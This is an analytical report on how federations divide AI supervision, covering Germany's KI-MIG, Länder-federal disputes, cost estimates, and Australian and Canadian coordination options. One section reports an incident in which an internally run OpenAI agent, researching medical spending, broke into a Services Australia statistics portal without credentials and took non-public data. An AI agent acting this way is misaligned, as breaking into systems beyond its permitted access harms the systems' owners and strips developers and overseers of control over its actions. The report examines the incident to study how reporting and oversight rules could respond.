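The AI Act gave member countries until 2 August 2025 to name their market surveillance authorities. Germany missed the deadline by almost a year, and in the meantime no German authority could fine anyone under the Act for a banned practice. Germany closed the gap with the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (KI-MIG), published in the official gazette, the Bundesgesetzblatt. The statute dates from 22 July 2026 and took effect a week later. Section 2 divides the work as follows.

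| AI system | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| Any system the statute does not assign elsewhere | Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) |
| AI in products such as lifts, toys and medical devices | The authority that already checks the product, often a Land's |
| AI directly connected with a regulated financial service | BaFin, the national financial supervisor |
| High-risk AI for policing, border control, courts and elections | An independent chamber at the Federal Network Agency |
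| AI that public bodies of a Land, including municipalities, use or supply | An authority chosen under that Land's law |
| AI that media companies use for journalism or advertising | An authority chosen under the Land's law |

The Federal Network Agency, which already regulated electricity, gas, telecommunications, postal and railway networks, now shares the supervision of some companies with other authorities. BaFin, the financial regulator, supervises AI that a bank uses to judge whether a customer can repay a loan, while the Federal Network Agency supervises AI that the bank uses to choose job applicants. The German government defended this split by arguing that the two systems pose quite different risks (Bundesregierung 2026). Without the split, BaFin would have to build expertise far outside its main job.

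The AI Act requires an especially independent supervisor for AI in policing, migration, justice and elections. In Germany, this supervisor is a chamber made up of the president and two vice-presidents of the Federal Network Agency. In this role, they may not take instructions from anyone. The Bundesrat (2026), the house of parliament in which the Länder governments vote, warned that a chamber of the agency's own leaders might not satisfy EU law. The Left Party made a similar objection in the lower house, according to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026). The government answered that it had examined the question and found the chamber independent enough.

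The chamber also covers less policing than its description suggests. Most German police officers work for a Land, so an authority chosen by that Land supervises how they use AI. In policing, the chamber covers only national bodies such as the Federal Police and, on a natural reading, the private companies that sell policing software.

Supervisors have weaker sanctions against public bodies than against companies. A company that uses a banned system risks a fine of up to €35 million or seven percent of its worldwide turnover, but section 17 of KI-MIG rules out fines against national, Länder and municipal bodies. The supervisor can still order a public body to stop using a system. Except in urgent cases and some others, it must first notify the office that oversees that body and let that office comment.

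National tax and customs offices have further protection. The Federal Network Agency can enforce the Act against them only with the Finance Ministry's agreement. If the two have not agreed by a deadline the agency sets, the ministry, which runs these offices, takes over the case.

People can send a complaint to the Federal Network Agency without working out which authority is responsible. The agency forwards the complaint and tells them where it went.

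### Why a national agency does not supervise the Länder

Article 83 of the Basic Law makes the Länder responsible for carrying out federal laws unless the constitution provides otherwise. The federal government applies the same principle to EU regulations, so it regards market surveillance as the Länder's own responsibility by default. Parliament can give the work to a national authority instead, as it did by putting most private companies under the Federal Network Agency. But the government saw considerable constitutional objections to a national agency supervising how a Land's own police, schools and tax offices use AI. The Länder also supervise AI in the media, because the 1961 broadcasting judgment confirmed their constitutional authority over programmes.

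The Basic Law also generally prohibits mixed administration, in which national and Länder authorities share decisions. In 2007 the Federal Constitutional Court applied this rule to job centres that the national employment agency and local governments ran jointly. The judges held that citizens must be able to tell which government is responsible for a decision. Parliament had to amend the constitution in 2010 to keep the joint job centres.

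Section 5 of KI-MIG therefore creates a coordination centre at the Federal Network Agency that can only advise. It helps other authorities with difficult technical decisions when they ask, offers training and recommends ways to test systems. It is also supposed to get authorities to answer common legal questions consistently, and can set up a committee where national and Länder supervisors discuss actual cases. The committee's conclusions are not binding, much like those of the Data Protection Conference. If Saxony's authority accepts a grading tool and Bavaria's rejects it, the centre can urge them to agree but cannot overrule either.

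### The dispute in the Bundesrat

In December 2025 the chancellor and the heads of the Länder governments agreed to pool technically demanding work and named the AI Act as an example. Two months later the national government sent the Bundesrat a bill that left much of that work with the Länder.

On 27 March 2026 the Bundesrat adopted an 18-point opinion. The Bundesrat wanted the Federal Network Agency to supervise AI in products such as toys and lifts. It wanted the Länder to be able to transfer supervision of their own public bodies to a national authority by treaty, and to have a year to prepare if they kept it. It also asked for the Länder to be explicitly allowed to run their own sandboxes for testing AI, and for the national government to cover the Länder's costs.

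The government turned down most of these requests on 1 April. It supported the idea of Länder sandboxes but saw no need for explicit permission, because the bill already let any market surveillance authority run one. A Land that wanted a sandbox would have to pay for it. The year's delay would have left the Federal Network Agency supervising the Länder's public bodies for that year, which raised the familiar constitutional problem. The government promised to consider the treaty clause, but the final statute does not contain one.

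The Bundestag, the lower house, passed the bill on 11 June after adding the committee of national and Länder supervisors, a more active role for the coordination centre and two evaluations of the whole arrangement. In an accompanying resolution, the Bundestag (2026) called for further work towards a "one-stop shop", as far as the federal order allows.

Business groups mainly wanted certainty. In April DIHK (2026), the umbrella group for chambers of commerce, called for the law to be finished quickly and for clearer rules on who supervises financial businesses outside BaFin's remit. The Bundestag then clarified that the Federal Network Agency supervises insurance brokers and similar intermediaries. On the day of the vote, Bitkom, the digital industry's association, welcomed the fact that companies would now know which authority was responsible (*Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt*, 2026).

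The Länder's digital ministers were less satisfied. On 26 June the Bundesrat's digital committee recommended calling the mediation committee, in which members of both houses negotiate a compromise. The digital committee wanted a fundamental revision of the law and supervision at national level, according to the Bundesrat's *Empfehlungen der Ausschüsse* (2026).

On 10 July the full chamber decided not to request mediation. The decision is one sentence long and gives no reasons (Bundesrat, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, 2026). Hesse opposed mediation (Hessische Landesvertretung, *Abstimmungsverhalten des Landes Hessen und Ergebnisliste*, 2026), as did Mecklenburg-Vorpommern (2026). Lower Saxony abstained (Niedersachsen, 2026), which has the same effect as voting no because Bundesrat decisions need an absolute majority of its 69 votes. Time may also have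 counted against mediation, since Germany was already late and further AI Act duties were due to start on 2 August.

KI-MIG did not legally need the Bundesrat's consent. The opening formula of the published statute mentions only the Bundestag's vote, and the Bundesrat voted only on mediation. When the constitution requires its consent, the Bundesrat votes on whether to give it. Its *Gesetz zur Weiterentwicklung der Digitalisierung in der Migrationsverwaltung* (2026) records such a vote on the same day, for a law on digital systems in migration administration. If mediation on KI-MIG had failed, the Bundesrat could have objected, but the Bundestag could have overridden the objection. The Länder could therefore have delayed the law and bargained over it, but not vetoed it.

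### The cost estimates

The government estimated that the draft law would cost the Länder and their municipalities €33.1 million a year and the national level about €15.9 million, according to the *Stellungnahme des Nationalen Normenkontrollrates* from the Nationaler Normenkontrollrat, an independent body that checks the cost of new laws. On these figures, the Länder and their municipalities would bear about two-thirds of the annual cost.

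The estimate of start-up costs is much harder to believe. It puts them at about €4 million for the national level and €28,000 for all sixteen Länder together, or €1,750 each, which is less than one inspector earns in a month. The Bundesrat objected that the Länder would have to hire staff and adapt their computer systems. The government replied that it had no concrete evidence that the figure was wrong.

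Officials based the Länder figures on surveys in October 2025 and January 2026, scaling up from Länder that carry out 76.5% of all market surveillance by Länder. The sample is large enough, but respondents had to estimate the cost of work that nobody had organised yet, and the Bundesrat complained that they had too little time to do so properly. Supervising public bodies was also a new task in the final draft. The annual figure is therefore a rough guess that could be too high or too low.

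Under Article 104a of the Basic Law, each level of government normally pays for carrying out its own tasks. The Bundesrat argued that the national government should pay because its law had caused the costs. The national government answered that the duty to supervise AI came from the EU, and that the Länder would have had to carry it out anyway.

### The case for a single supervisor

The digital committee argued mainly that few people can test a complex AI system, and that sixteen Länder and several national authorities would compete to hire them. It also feared that authorities would interpret the same EU rules differently, leaving companies unsure what was legal.

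The Länder develop tax software through a shared programme called KONSENS, in which one Land writes software that tax offices in all sixteen use. If the software contained AI, up to sixteen authorities could assess the same software and reach different conclusions. The Bundesrat proposed that the authority of the Land that developed it should decide for all of them. The government said it would consider the proposal, but the statute does not include it.

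Too few staff could also weaken safety directly, because the supervisor could end up approving a test plan that nobody there had read. A company needs the supervisor's approval to test a high-risk system on real people outside a sandbox. Under section 14 of KI-MIG, approval is automatic if the supervisor does not respond within 30 days.

For AI in products, the reasons for local supervision are mostly practical. An inspector who already checks infusion pumps knows what a wrong dose does to a patient, and the danger of the pump's AI depends on the dose it can deliver. The German federal government argued that one authority should therefore assess the product and its AI together, and added that companies would keep their existing contacts. A national AI agency would have to learn about pumps, toys and lifts, or manufacturers would face two inspectors.

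The argument for having each Land supervise its own public bodies is accountability. A Land's police answer to its interior minister and parliament, and an order from a national agency to switch off their software would make it less clear who is responsible for them. But a Land that chooses the supervisor of its own police may choose a lenient one, and that supervisor cannot impose fines.

The committee's case is convincing for software that is identical everywhere, such as the tax program, but much weaker for AI built into a product that Länder inspectors already know. The Länder could also try to solve part of the problem themselves by setting up a joint office for public-sector AI, similar to the one they already run in Munich to approve testing bodies for machines and other products. The government left open whether one Land's authority could make binding assessments for the others, because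 that depends mainly on the Länder's own law. The Länder would have to pay for a joint office themselves, which may explain why they preferred a national one.

The government must complete its first evaluation of the new structure within 18 months, by late January 2028. The Annex III duties start less than two months before that deadline, so the evaluation can show whether the authorities cooperate but will contain almost no evidence on how well they enforce the high-risk rules. The evaluation due by mid-2029 should be more informative.

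### Three systems and their supervisors

Suppose a state school in Bavaria uses software to grade essays. Grading is on the Annex III list, so the software is high-risk, and an authority chosen under Bavarian law supervises how the school uses it. From December 2027 that authority can order the school to stop if no teacher oversees the grading, but it cannot fine the school. If officials are unsure whether the software counts as high-risk, they can ask the Federal Network Agency for advice, provided their ministry pays. The private company that sells the software appears to answer to the Federal Network Agency for the software's design.

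A chemical company buys the same software to mark its trainees' exams. Annex III also covers vocational training, but here the Federal Network Agency supervises the user as well as the seller. If the software gives a trainee a failing mark and this seriously affects her, she can ask the company to explain the software's role in the decision. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to €50,000. A pupil at the state school has the same right to an explanation, but nobody can fine the school for refusing.

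A metal press that uses a camera and AI to stop when a hand comes too close is harder to classify. The original AI Act treated the press as a product containing high-risk AI, and the Länder inspectors who already check machines would have supervised it. The Digital Omnibus moved machinery to a part of Annex I where most of the Act's high-risk duties do not apply directly. Instead, the Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to EU machinery law, according to the Bundestag's committee report. The same Länder inspectors will check the press, but under machinery law. They can still ask the coordination centre for help, because the Bundestag amended the bill to allow it.

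### Austria's stronger national control

Austria, another federation bound by the AI Act, gives its national government more control than Germany does over how the Länder carry out national law. In many fields the governor of each Land administers national law on the national government's behalf, and ministers in Vienna can give governors binding instructions. If Austria put governors in charge of checking AI in products, a minister could order all nine to apply the same test. Germany's government would need the Bundesrat's consent to do that.

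Austria's constitution also allows a form of mixed administration in schools. Since 2019, each Land has had an education directorate that belongs to both levels of government. A directorate could set one policy on grading software for the schools it oversees without anyone first deciding which level was responsible. Under Austria's system of instructions, however, if a minister chose a poor test for AI in products, all nine Länder would have to use it.

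## Whether state action fills safety gaps or fragments standards

If each Austrian Land chose its own test for AI in products, one bad test would do less damage than a bad national test, but a company selling nationwide might have to pass nine different tests. People who argue about state AI laws mostly disagree about whether limiting the damage from a bad test justifies the extra testing.

### The argument for state action

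Supporters of state AI laws say that national law is absent or slow. This is true of five of the six federations, because only Germany has a general AI law in force. Canada's lapsed bill spent two and a half years in Parliament, and Brazil's has been in the lower house since March 2025. But states are not reliably faster. Ontario passed its public-sector statute in November 2024, and its AI duties do not yet apply to anyone.

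Supporters also argue that local needs differ. Hospital software for Montreal has to handle French, and a data centre that suits a wet region could strain the water supply of a dry one. At the workshop described by Whittington and colleagues, participants said that constituent units can fit their AI policies to local threats and priorities. They also said that regulating AI helps a state resist what it sees as national encroachment, a motive that has little to do with safety. Needs differ less for hiring software, because a tool that marks down older applicants does the same harm in Calgary as in Halifax.

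State laws can also serve as experiments, letting other governments copy a rule that works while limiting the harm from a failed one to a single state. But others can learn from a rule only if somebody measures its results. Most of the evidence on Ontario's rule on job advertisements comes from a job site that searches advertisements for keywords. In 1980 the economist Susan Rose-Ackerman pointed out that each government also has a reason to wait for others to experiment, because it can then copy their successes without taking the risk of failure itself.

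### The argument against it

Opponents reply that companies sell the same system across the country, so one state's rule affects everyone. This objection is largely true of chatbots but matters less for rules about how AI is used, because an employer in Ontario can disclose that it uses CV-scoring software without the vendor changing the software.

Critics of separate state rules say these cost companies more than the protection they provide is worth, but hardly anyone has collected the figures this claim depends on.

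Small governments often lack expertise. Prince Edward Island has fewer than 200,000 people and could hardly run its own laboratory for testing AI. National governments are short of experts too. When Australia announced its AI regulator in November 2026, the Australian Computer Society asked where the people qualified to test models would come from, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Small governments can partly solve this by pooling staff, as Canada's privacy regulators did when they investigated ChatGPT.

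Finally, harms can cross borders, and a state may do less to prevent those that fall outside its own. Brazilian counties seem to have tolerated more river pollution where it would soon flow into a neighbour's territory. A state could be similarly lenient towards a company whose software mostly harms people elsewhere.

### Oates's conditions

In *Fiscal Federalism* (1972), the American economist Wallace Oates worked out when a local government should provide a public service. His decentralisation theorem compares local governments, each choosing the level of service its own residents want, with a national government that provides the same level everywhere. Local provision is at least as efficient under three conditions:

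1. The service affects only people in the area that provides it.
2. It costs no more to provide locally than nationally.
3. The national government would provide the same level everywhere.

The gain from local provision depends on how much people's needs and wishes differ from place to place, and there is none if everyone wants the same thing.

A rule on how hospitals use triage software comes fairly close to meeting these conditions. Most of the patients live nearby, and hospitals differ in their languages, staff and equipment. The rule falls short on cost, because a vendor may have to prove the same thing to several provinces. A rule on releasing a frontier model is far from meeting the conditions, since a dangerous model can harm people anywhere and few residents of any province would want weaker protection against biological weapons.

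Oates wrote about government services funded by taxes. With regulation, companies bear much of the cost, and many of them are based elsewhere. A state may therefore demand too much, since outsiders pay for compliance. It may also demand too little if outsiders suffer the harm. A national government can also set a minimum and let states exceed it, as Canada does with carbon prices, instead of imposing the same level everywhere.

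### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A country has four provinces, and 50 companies each sell one triage program to hospitals in all four. Assessing each program under one set of rules costs $40,000 a year.

Under a single national rule, the 50 companies each spend $40,000 a year on an assessment, or $2 million in total, and the rule prevents harm worth $15 million. Four provincial rules fit local conditions better and prevent harm worth $20 million, which is $5 million more. But each company now needs four assessments, which raises the total cost to $8 million. One province also keeps its rule weak to attract developers, which causes $0.5 million of harm to patients who travel there from the other three.

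| Arrangement (invented figures, $ million a year) | Harm prevented | Compliance cost | Spillover | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One national rule | 15 | 2 | 0 | 13 |
| Four provincial rules | 20 | 8 | 0.5 | 11.5 |
| Four provincial rules, with 60% of each extra assessment reused | 20 | 4.4 | 0.5 | 15.1 |

The national rule is better than four entirely separate ones by $1.5 million. If the provinces accept shared documents, so that each extra assessment costs only $16,000, provincial rules are better by $2.1 million. The national rule would again be better if the spillover rose above $2.6 million.

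If there is no national rule, provincial rules are worthwhile as long as their benefits exceed their costs, which they easily do in this example. Canada today is closer to this situation, so an argument that a national rule would be cheaper is not by itself a reason for a province to do nothing.

### Three questions for existing measures

The measures that states and provinces have already taken can be judged partly by whether each one covered a risk that nothing else covered, whether it forced companies to change their product or repeat an assessment, and whether other governments copied it.

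| Measure | New protection | Different product or repeated assessment | Copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec's right to an explanation | Yes, for decisions made entirely by software | No different product, but businesses need a way to explain and review decisions | Similar duties in later national bills |
| Ontario's rule on job advertisements | A little: applicants learn that AI is involved | No | By some employers, but apparently by no other province |
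| New South Wales's duties on digital work systems | Partly: much of it spells out an existing duty | Too early to know | Not yet |
| New South Wales's assessments of government AI | Yes | An extra assessment for each project | Other Australian governments later agreed on common principles |
| Goiás's AI law | Partly, with an exception when a human makes the final decision | Little sign of it | No clear case |
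| Victoria's order to block ChatGPT in child protection | Yes, for one department | No | No clear case |

Quebec is the strongest example of a province filling a gap. A job applicant rejected by software could already complain of discrimination, but Quebec's private-sector privacy law is the only one in Canada that specifically requires the company to explain an automated decision. Whether other governments learned from Quebec is less clear. Quebec's government introduced the rule in June 2020 and the national government proposed a similar one five months later, but both could have borrowed from European law. Since June 2025, Alberta has had a narrower rule requiring public bodies to tell people when they use automated systems to make decisions about them.

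None of these measures appears to have forced a company to build a separate version of its product. The ChatGPT findings came closest, but OpenAI responded to the regulators' disagreement by making the same changes for everyone.

This is weaker evidence against fragmentation than it looks, since several of the measures cause little trouble because they require little. Ontario's one-sentence disclosure, for example, does nothing to stop hiring software from discriminating. If Ontario required an annual bias audit and Quebec required a different one, applicants would get more protection, but vendors would have good reason to complain about having to do both.

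### What compliance costs

Etemad has made the most detailed count of overlapping AI rules in Canada. He found 127 requirements in five sets of rules. He classed 23 as overlapping, meaning that more than one government imposes the same obligation, and only two as potential conflicts. Even in those two cases, an organisation can obey both sets of rules. In one, the national directive calls for outside experts to review higher-risk systems, while Ontario emphasises internal oversight.

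Etemad also estimates the time and money spent on this repetition, using data from 15 organisations. Those that assess a system separately for each jurisdiction need 12 to 16 weeks and 192 to 256 hours of work, and pay $45,000 to $75,000 for outside advice if they lack their own experts. They still miss 15% of the requirements on average. Between 60% and 70% of the content in their separate sets of documents overlaps.

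These figures call for some caution, partly because Etemad's firm sells a remedy for the problem. Ten of the 15 organisations were public bodies, which mostly follow their own government's AI rules and so should seldom need four assessments. The five sets of rules also include Ontario's AI duties, which are not yet in effect, and British Columbia's principles, which nobody can enforce. The work would take one person about five or six full-time weeks, spread over three or four months. Etemad concludes that an organisation with ten or more systems faces costs of over $500,000 a year, but that holds only if it assesses about ten systems every year. He estimates that keeping a system's documents up to date takes just 40 to 60 hours a year.

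Other sources mostly assert that the cost is high. Stevenson and da Mota cite the head of Canvass AI, a Toronto industrial software company, who told a World Trade Organization committee that complying with different jurisdictions' rules was among the company's highest costs. That is one company's testimony, and it concerns differences between countries. In *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) argue that companies are unsure which rules to follow and whether state and provincial rules apply to them. This is plausible, but it is not a measurement of cost, and Google's charitable arm funded the work.

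Fragmentation is more visible in data centre regulation, because a company needs separate approval for each site. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *Australian Government announces mandatory AI standards for large-scale data centres* (2026), Australia's planned national framework is meant to streamline approvals that now differ between jurisdictions. But power and water limits on a data centre do not address the safety of the models it runs.

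Nobody seems to have measured the benefits of state rules either. There is no good estimate of how many wrongly rejected applicants in Quebec have used their right to an explanation, or how many got the job afterwards. Without such figures, any claim about whether the protection from state AI rules outweighs their costs is a guess.

### Why frontier models are different

No state or province in the six federations appears to require developers to test frontier models for dangerous abilities. This leaves a safety gap, but state laws are a poor way to fill it.

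Testing whether a model can help someone make biological weapons takes rare expertise and sometimes secret information. If Australia's six states each ran their own tests, they would compete for the same few experts and give more people access to dangerous results. A state that found a serious problem could ban the model from its own market, but it would still be at risk if someone published the model's weights elsewhere.

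A large state might still set a standard for everyone if its market is valuable enough that a developer would rather change its model than lose access. Stevenson and da Mota argue that even Canada is too small to make foreign companies adopt its rules the way the European Union can with its 450 million people. A company would lose little by withdrawing from Manitoba, which has about 1.5 million people.

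States can still help limit the damage that a frontier model might cause, even without authority over its developer. They can secure their hospitals' computers, train their police to deal with AI-assisted fraud and plan for an attack on the water supply.

### The Medicare breach

An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal in June 2026, and the incident is a practical test of what a state could do. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in the national parliament.

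Early on 19 June, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. OpenAI was running it internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to a statistics portal of Services Australia, the national agency responsible for Medicare. It found a way to run commands on the portal's server without an account or password, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information.

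OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review covering billions of agent runs. It told Services Australia on 10 September by emailing an inbox for tips from the public. Staff there noticed the email almost 36 hours later. The news took nine days from the email to reach the prime minister's office, the country's AI Safety Institute and the national cyber security coordinator.

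The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet later reviewed the incident and the government's response. Its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found OpenAI's disclosure inadequate in both timing and method. It also faulted the government's procedures, which worked well for malicious attacks but were not designed for an incident like this one. The review recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting, with deadlines, of cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour (when a model acts against its developers' intentions).

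The Australian government plans to introduce a law in 2027 under which its AI Safety Institute would evaluate models and the promised regulator would impose penalties. Developers would also have to assess risks and keep disclosing how they manage safety and security, according to White in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*. The government is also considering a crime of failing to prevent harm, which would apply to companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing it.

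A reporting deadline alone would not have brought the news quickly. OpenAI sent its email 83 days after the breach, and the company is known to have recorded the breach 54 days after it happened. A duty to report known incidents would have shortened mainly the last 29 days. To shorten the first 54, a law would have to make developers monitor their own agents. A law on testing models before release would not have covered this agent, because OpenAI was using it internally. The duties the government announced in November could cover such agents, because they include security controls during development.

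An Australian state could have done little about this breach, because the portal belonged to a national agency and the agent was running inside an American company that no Australian state supervises. But the agent went from one health agency to another in search of data, and it could have tried a state health department next.

Suppose it had broken into a hospital statistics portal in Queensland. The state could have found and fixed the weakness beforehand, kept non-public files off servers connected to the internet, and watched its security inbox around the clock. If the state bought services from OpenAI, its contract could have required the company to report any intrusion to a named official within a day. The state needs no new constitutional power to take these steps, and they would also help against human hackers.

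Queensland could also have made it a crime to fail to prevent an AI system from breaking into computers in the state. Australian states can apply their criminal law to conduct elsewhere that has a real connection with the state. Proving the offence would be harder, because Queensland's police would need OpenAI's internal records, probably with help from the United States. A national regulator would have a better chance of getting those records because it would have power over the company's access to the whole Australian market.

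Information Age reports that Albanese called the breach's direct effects minor but warned that a similar incident elsewhere could be more serious. On these facts, a state law could have added a penalty afterwards, but only OpenAI could have noticed the agent's behaviour early.

### Mutual recognition

Governments can keep their own laws and agree to accept each other's decisions. Under a scheme that began in 1992, a company that can lawfully sell a product in one Australian state can generally sell it in the others without meeting their standards. People registered in a licensed occupation in one state can likewise use that registration to register in another. The Productivity Commission, a national advisory body, has reviewed the scheme several times and found that it generally works well.

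Under mutual recognition, a product that can legally be sold in one state can be sold in the others, so the state with the lowest standard can set it for everyone. Australia's scheme addresses this problem by letting a state exempt a product for up to 12 months, on grounds such as health or safety, while ministers consider a common standard. A state could use a similar clause to keep out a medical chatbot that had given dangerous advice.

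The existing scheme would have little effect on AI regulation, because it covers the sale of goods and the right to practise an occupation. A company that runs software on its own servers mostly sells a service. The scheme also lets states regulate how people use a product after buying it, so the New South Wales duties on warehouse software would still apply.

Canada's governments signed a mutual recognition agreement for most goods in November 2025, so it has little track record yet. Naglie's proposal for portable compliance would extend mutual recognition to AI assessments. Stevenson and da Mota suggest joint sandboxes, in which a company tests one system against several countries' rules at once. Provinces could set up similar sandboxes for their own rules.

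Recognising another state's test results is safer than recognising its approvals. A hospital in Brisbane could accept a Sydney laboratory's measurement of a triage tool's error rate and still decide that the rate is too high.

### Identical laws

States can also pass the same law. Since 2011, Australia's states have applied a single national consumer law as their own, so a company selling a faulty app faces the same rules in Perth and Melbourne. This makes the law slower to change, because the national government needs the support of several states to amend it.

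Australia's model safety laws show how identical laws can diverge. Most states adopted the model within two years of its completion in 2011, Western Australia followed in 2022, and Victoria never did. States that adopted it can still amend their own versions, as New South Wales did when it added its duties on digital work systems. That change may turn out to be a useful experiment, but an employer with warehouses in Sydney and Brisbane now has to consult two different versions of the law.

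German Länder use treaties, which keep their rules more uniform but usually need every Land to agree. In December 2020 the government of Saxony-Anhalt withdrew a bill approving an 86-cent rise in the monthly broadcasting fee, which blocked the rise in all sixteen Länder. The Federal Constitutional Court put the increase into effect with a ruling the following summer. A treaty on AI in schools or police forces would face the same risk each time the Länder wanted to update it.

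### Referring powers to the national parliament

Australian states can give the national parliament a power it lacks. Under section 51(xxxvii) of the constitution, a state parliament can refer a subject to the national parliament, and the resulting law applies in the states that referred the subject or later adopt the law.

In 1990 Australia's High Court held that the national parliament could regulate existing corporations but not the process of forming them. The national and state governments then tried a cooperative scheme based on matching state laws, but further High Court rulings weakened it in 1999 and 2000. In 2001 every state referred the necessary power to the national parliament, and Australia has had a single national company law ever since. The states also referred powers over terrorism after the attacks of September 2001.

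The main gap in a national law on frontier models would be individuals who publish dangerous AI models, because the corporations power does not reach them. The states could fill that gap with a short referral on the release of such models, and they would keep their authority over AI in hospitals and schools.

But a single state can leave a gap in national coverage by not referring its power. Western Australia never referred its power over private-sector employment, so some small businesses there, such as sole traders and partnerships, still follow state labour law. States also limit what they give up by referring only the power to enact a specific text or by setting an expiry date. The national parliament may then have to ask the states for a new referral when the technology changes, which for AI could be within a year.

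India's constitution has a similar procedure, which several states used for the 1974 law on water pollution, but a state that consents cannot later amend or repeal the law for itself. Canadian provinces cannot refer powers in this way, because the Supreme Court of Canada held in 1951 that Parliament and the provincial legislatures may not hand their lawmaking powers to each other. The two levels of government have to pass matching laws or give powers to a common agency instead.

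### Conferences of ministers

Germany's Permanent Conference of Digital Ministers is the lightest of these arrangements. The ministers first met in April 2024, and their decisions bind nobody.

In 2026 the Länder's digital ministers wanted national supervision under the AI Act, but the Bundesrat did not take up their call for mediation. A digital minister who agrees to a position at their conference still has to persuade the rest of the state cabinet, including a finance minister who may consider only the cost.

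The older conference of German education ministers, which dates from 1948, has only partly aligned standards across the Länder. Under its agreements, a school-leaving certificate from one Land gives access to universities in all the others. Yet in 2017 the Federal Constitutional Court found that grades from different Länder were still not comparable enough to decide admission to medical school without some correction. AI developers release new models every few months, so a conference that needs decades to align its members would be of limited use for AI regulation.

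Political pressure can make ministers move faster. After a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in 1996, Australia's national and state governments agreed on much stricter gun laws within two weeks, and the states then passed them. But Philip Alpers and Amélie Rossetti concluded in 2017 that no state had fully complied with the agreement. In August 2026, after the attack at Bondi Beach, the country's leaders signed an updated version at a meeting where they also discussed AI, according to the Prime Minister.

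The national government intends to put its AI standards into law in early 2027, so those leaders are not relying on an agreement alone for data centres. If the law passes, a state that later stops supporting the agreement will still have to meet the legal minimum.
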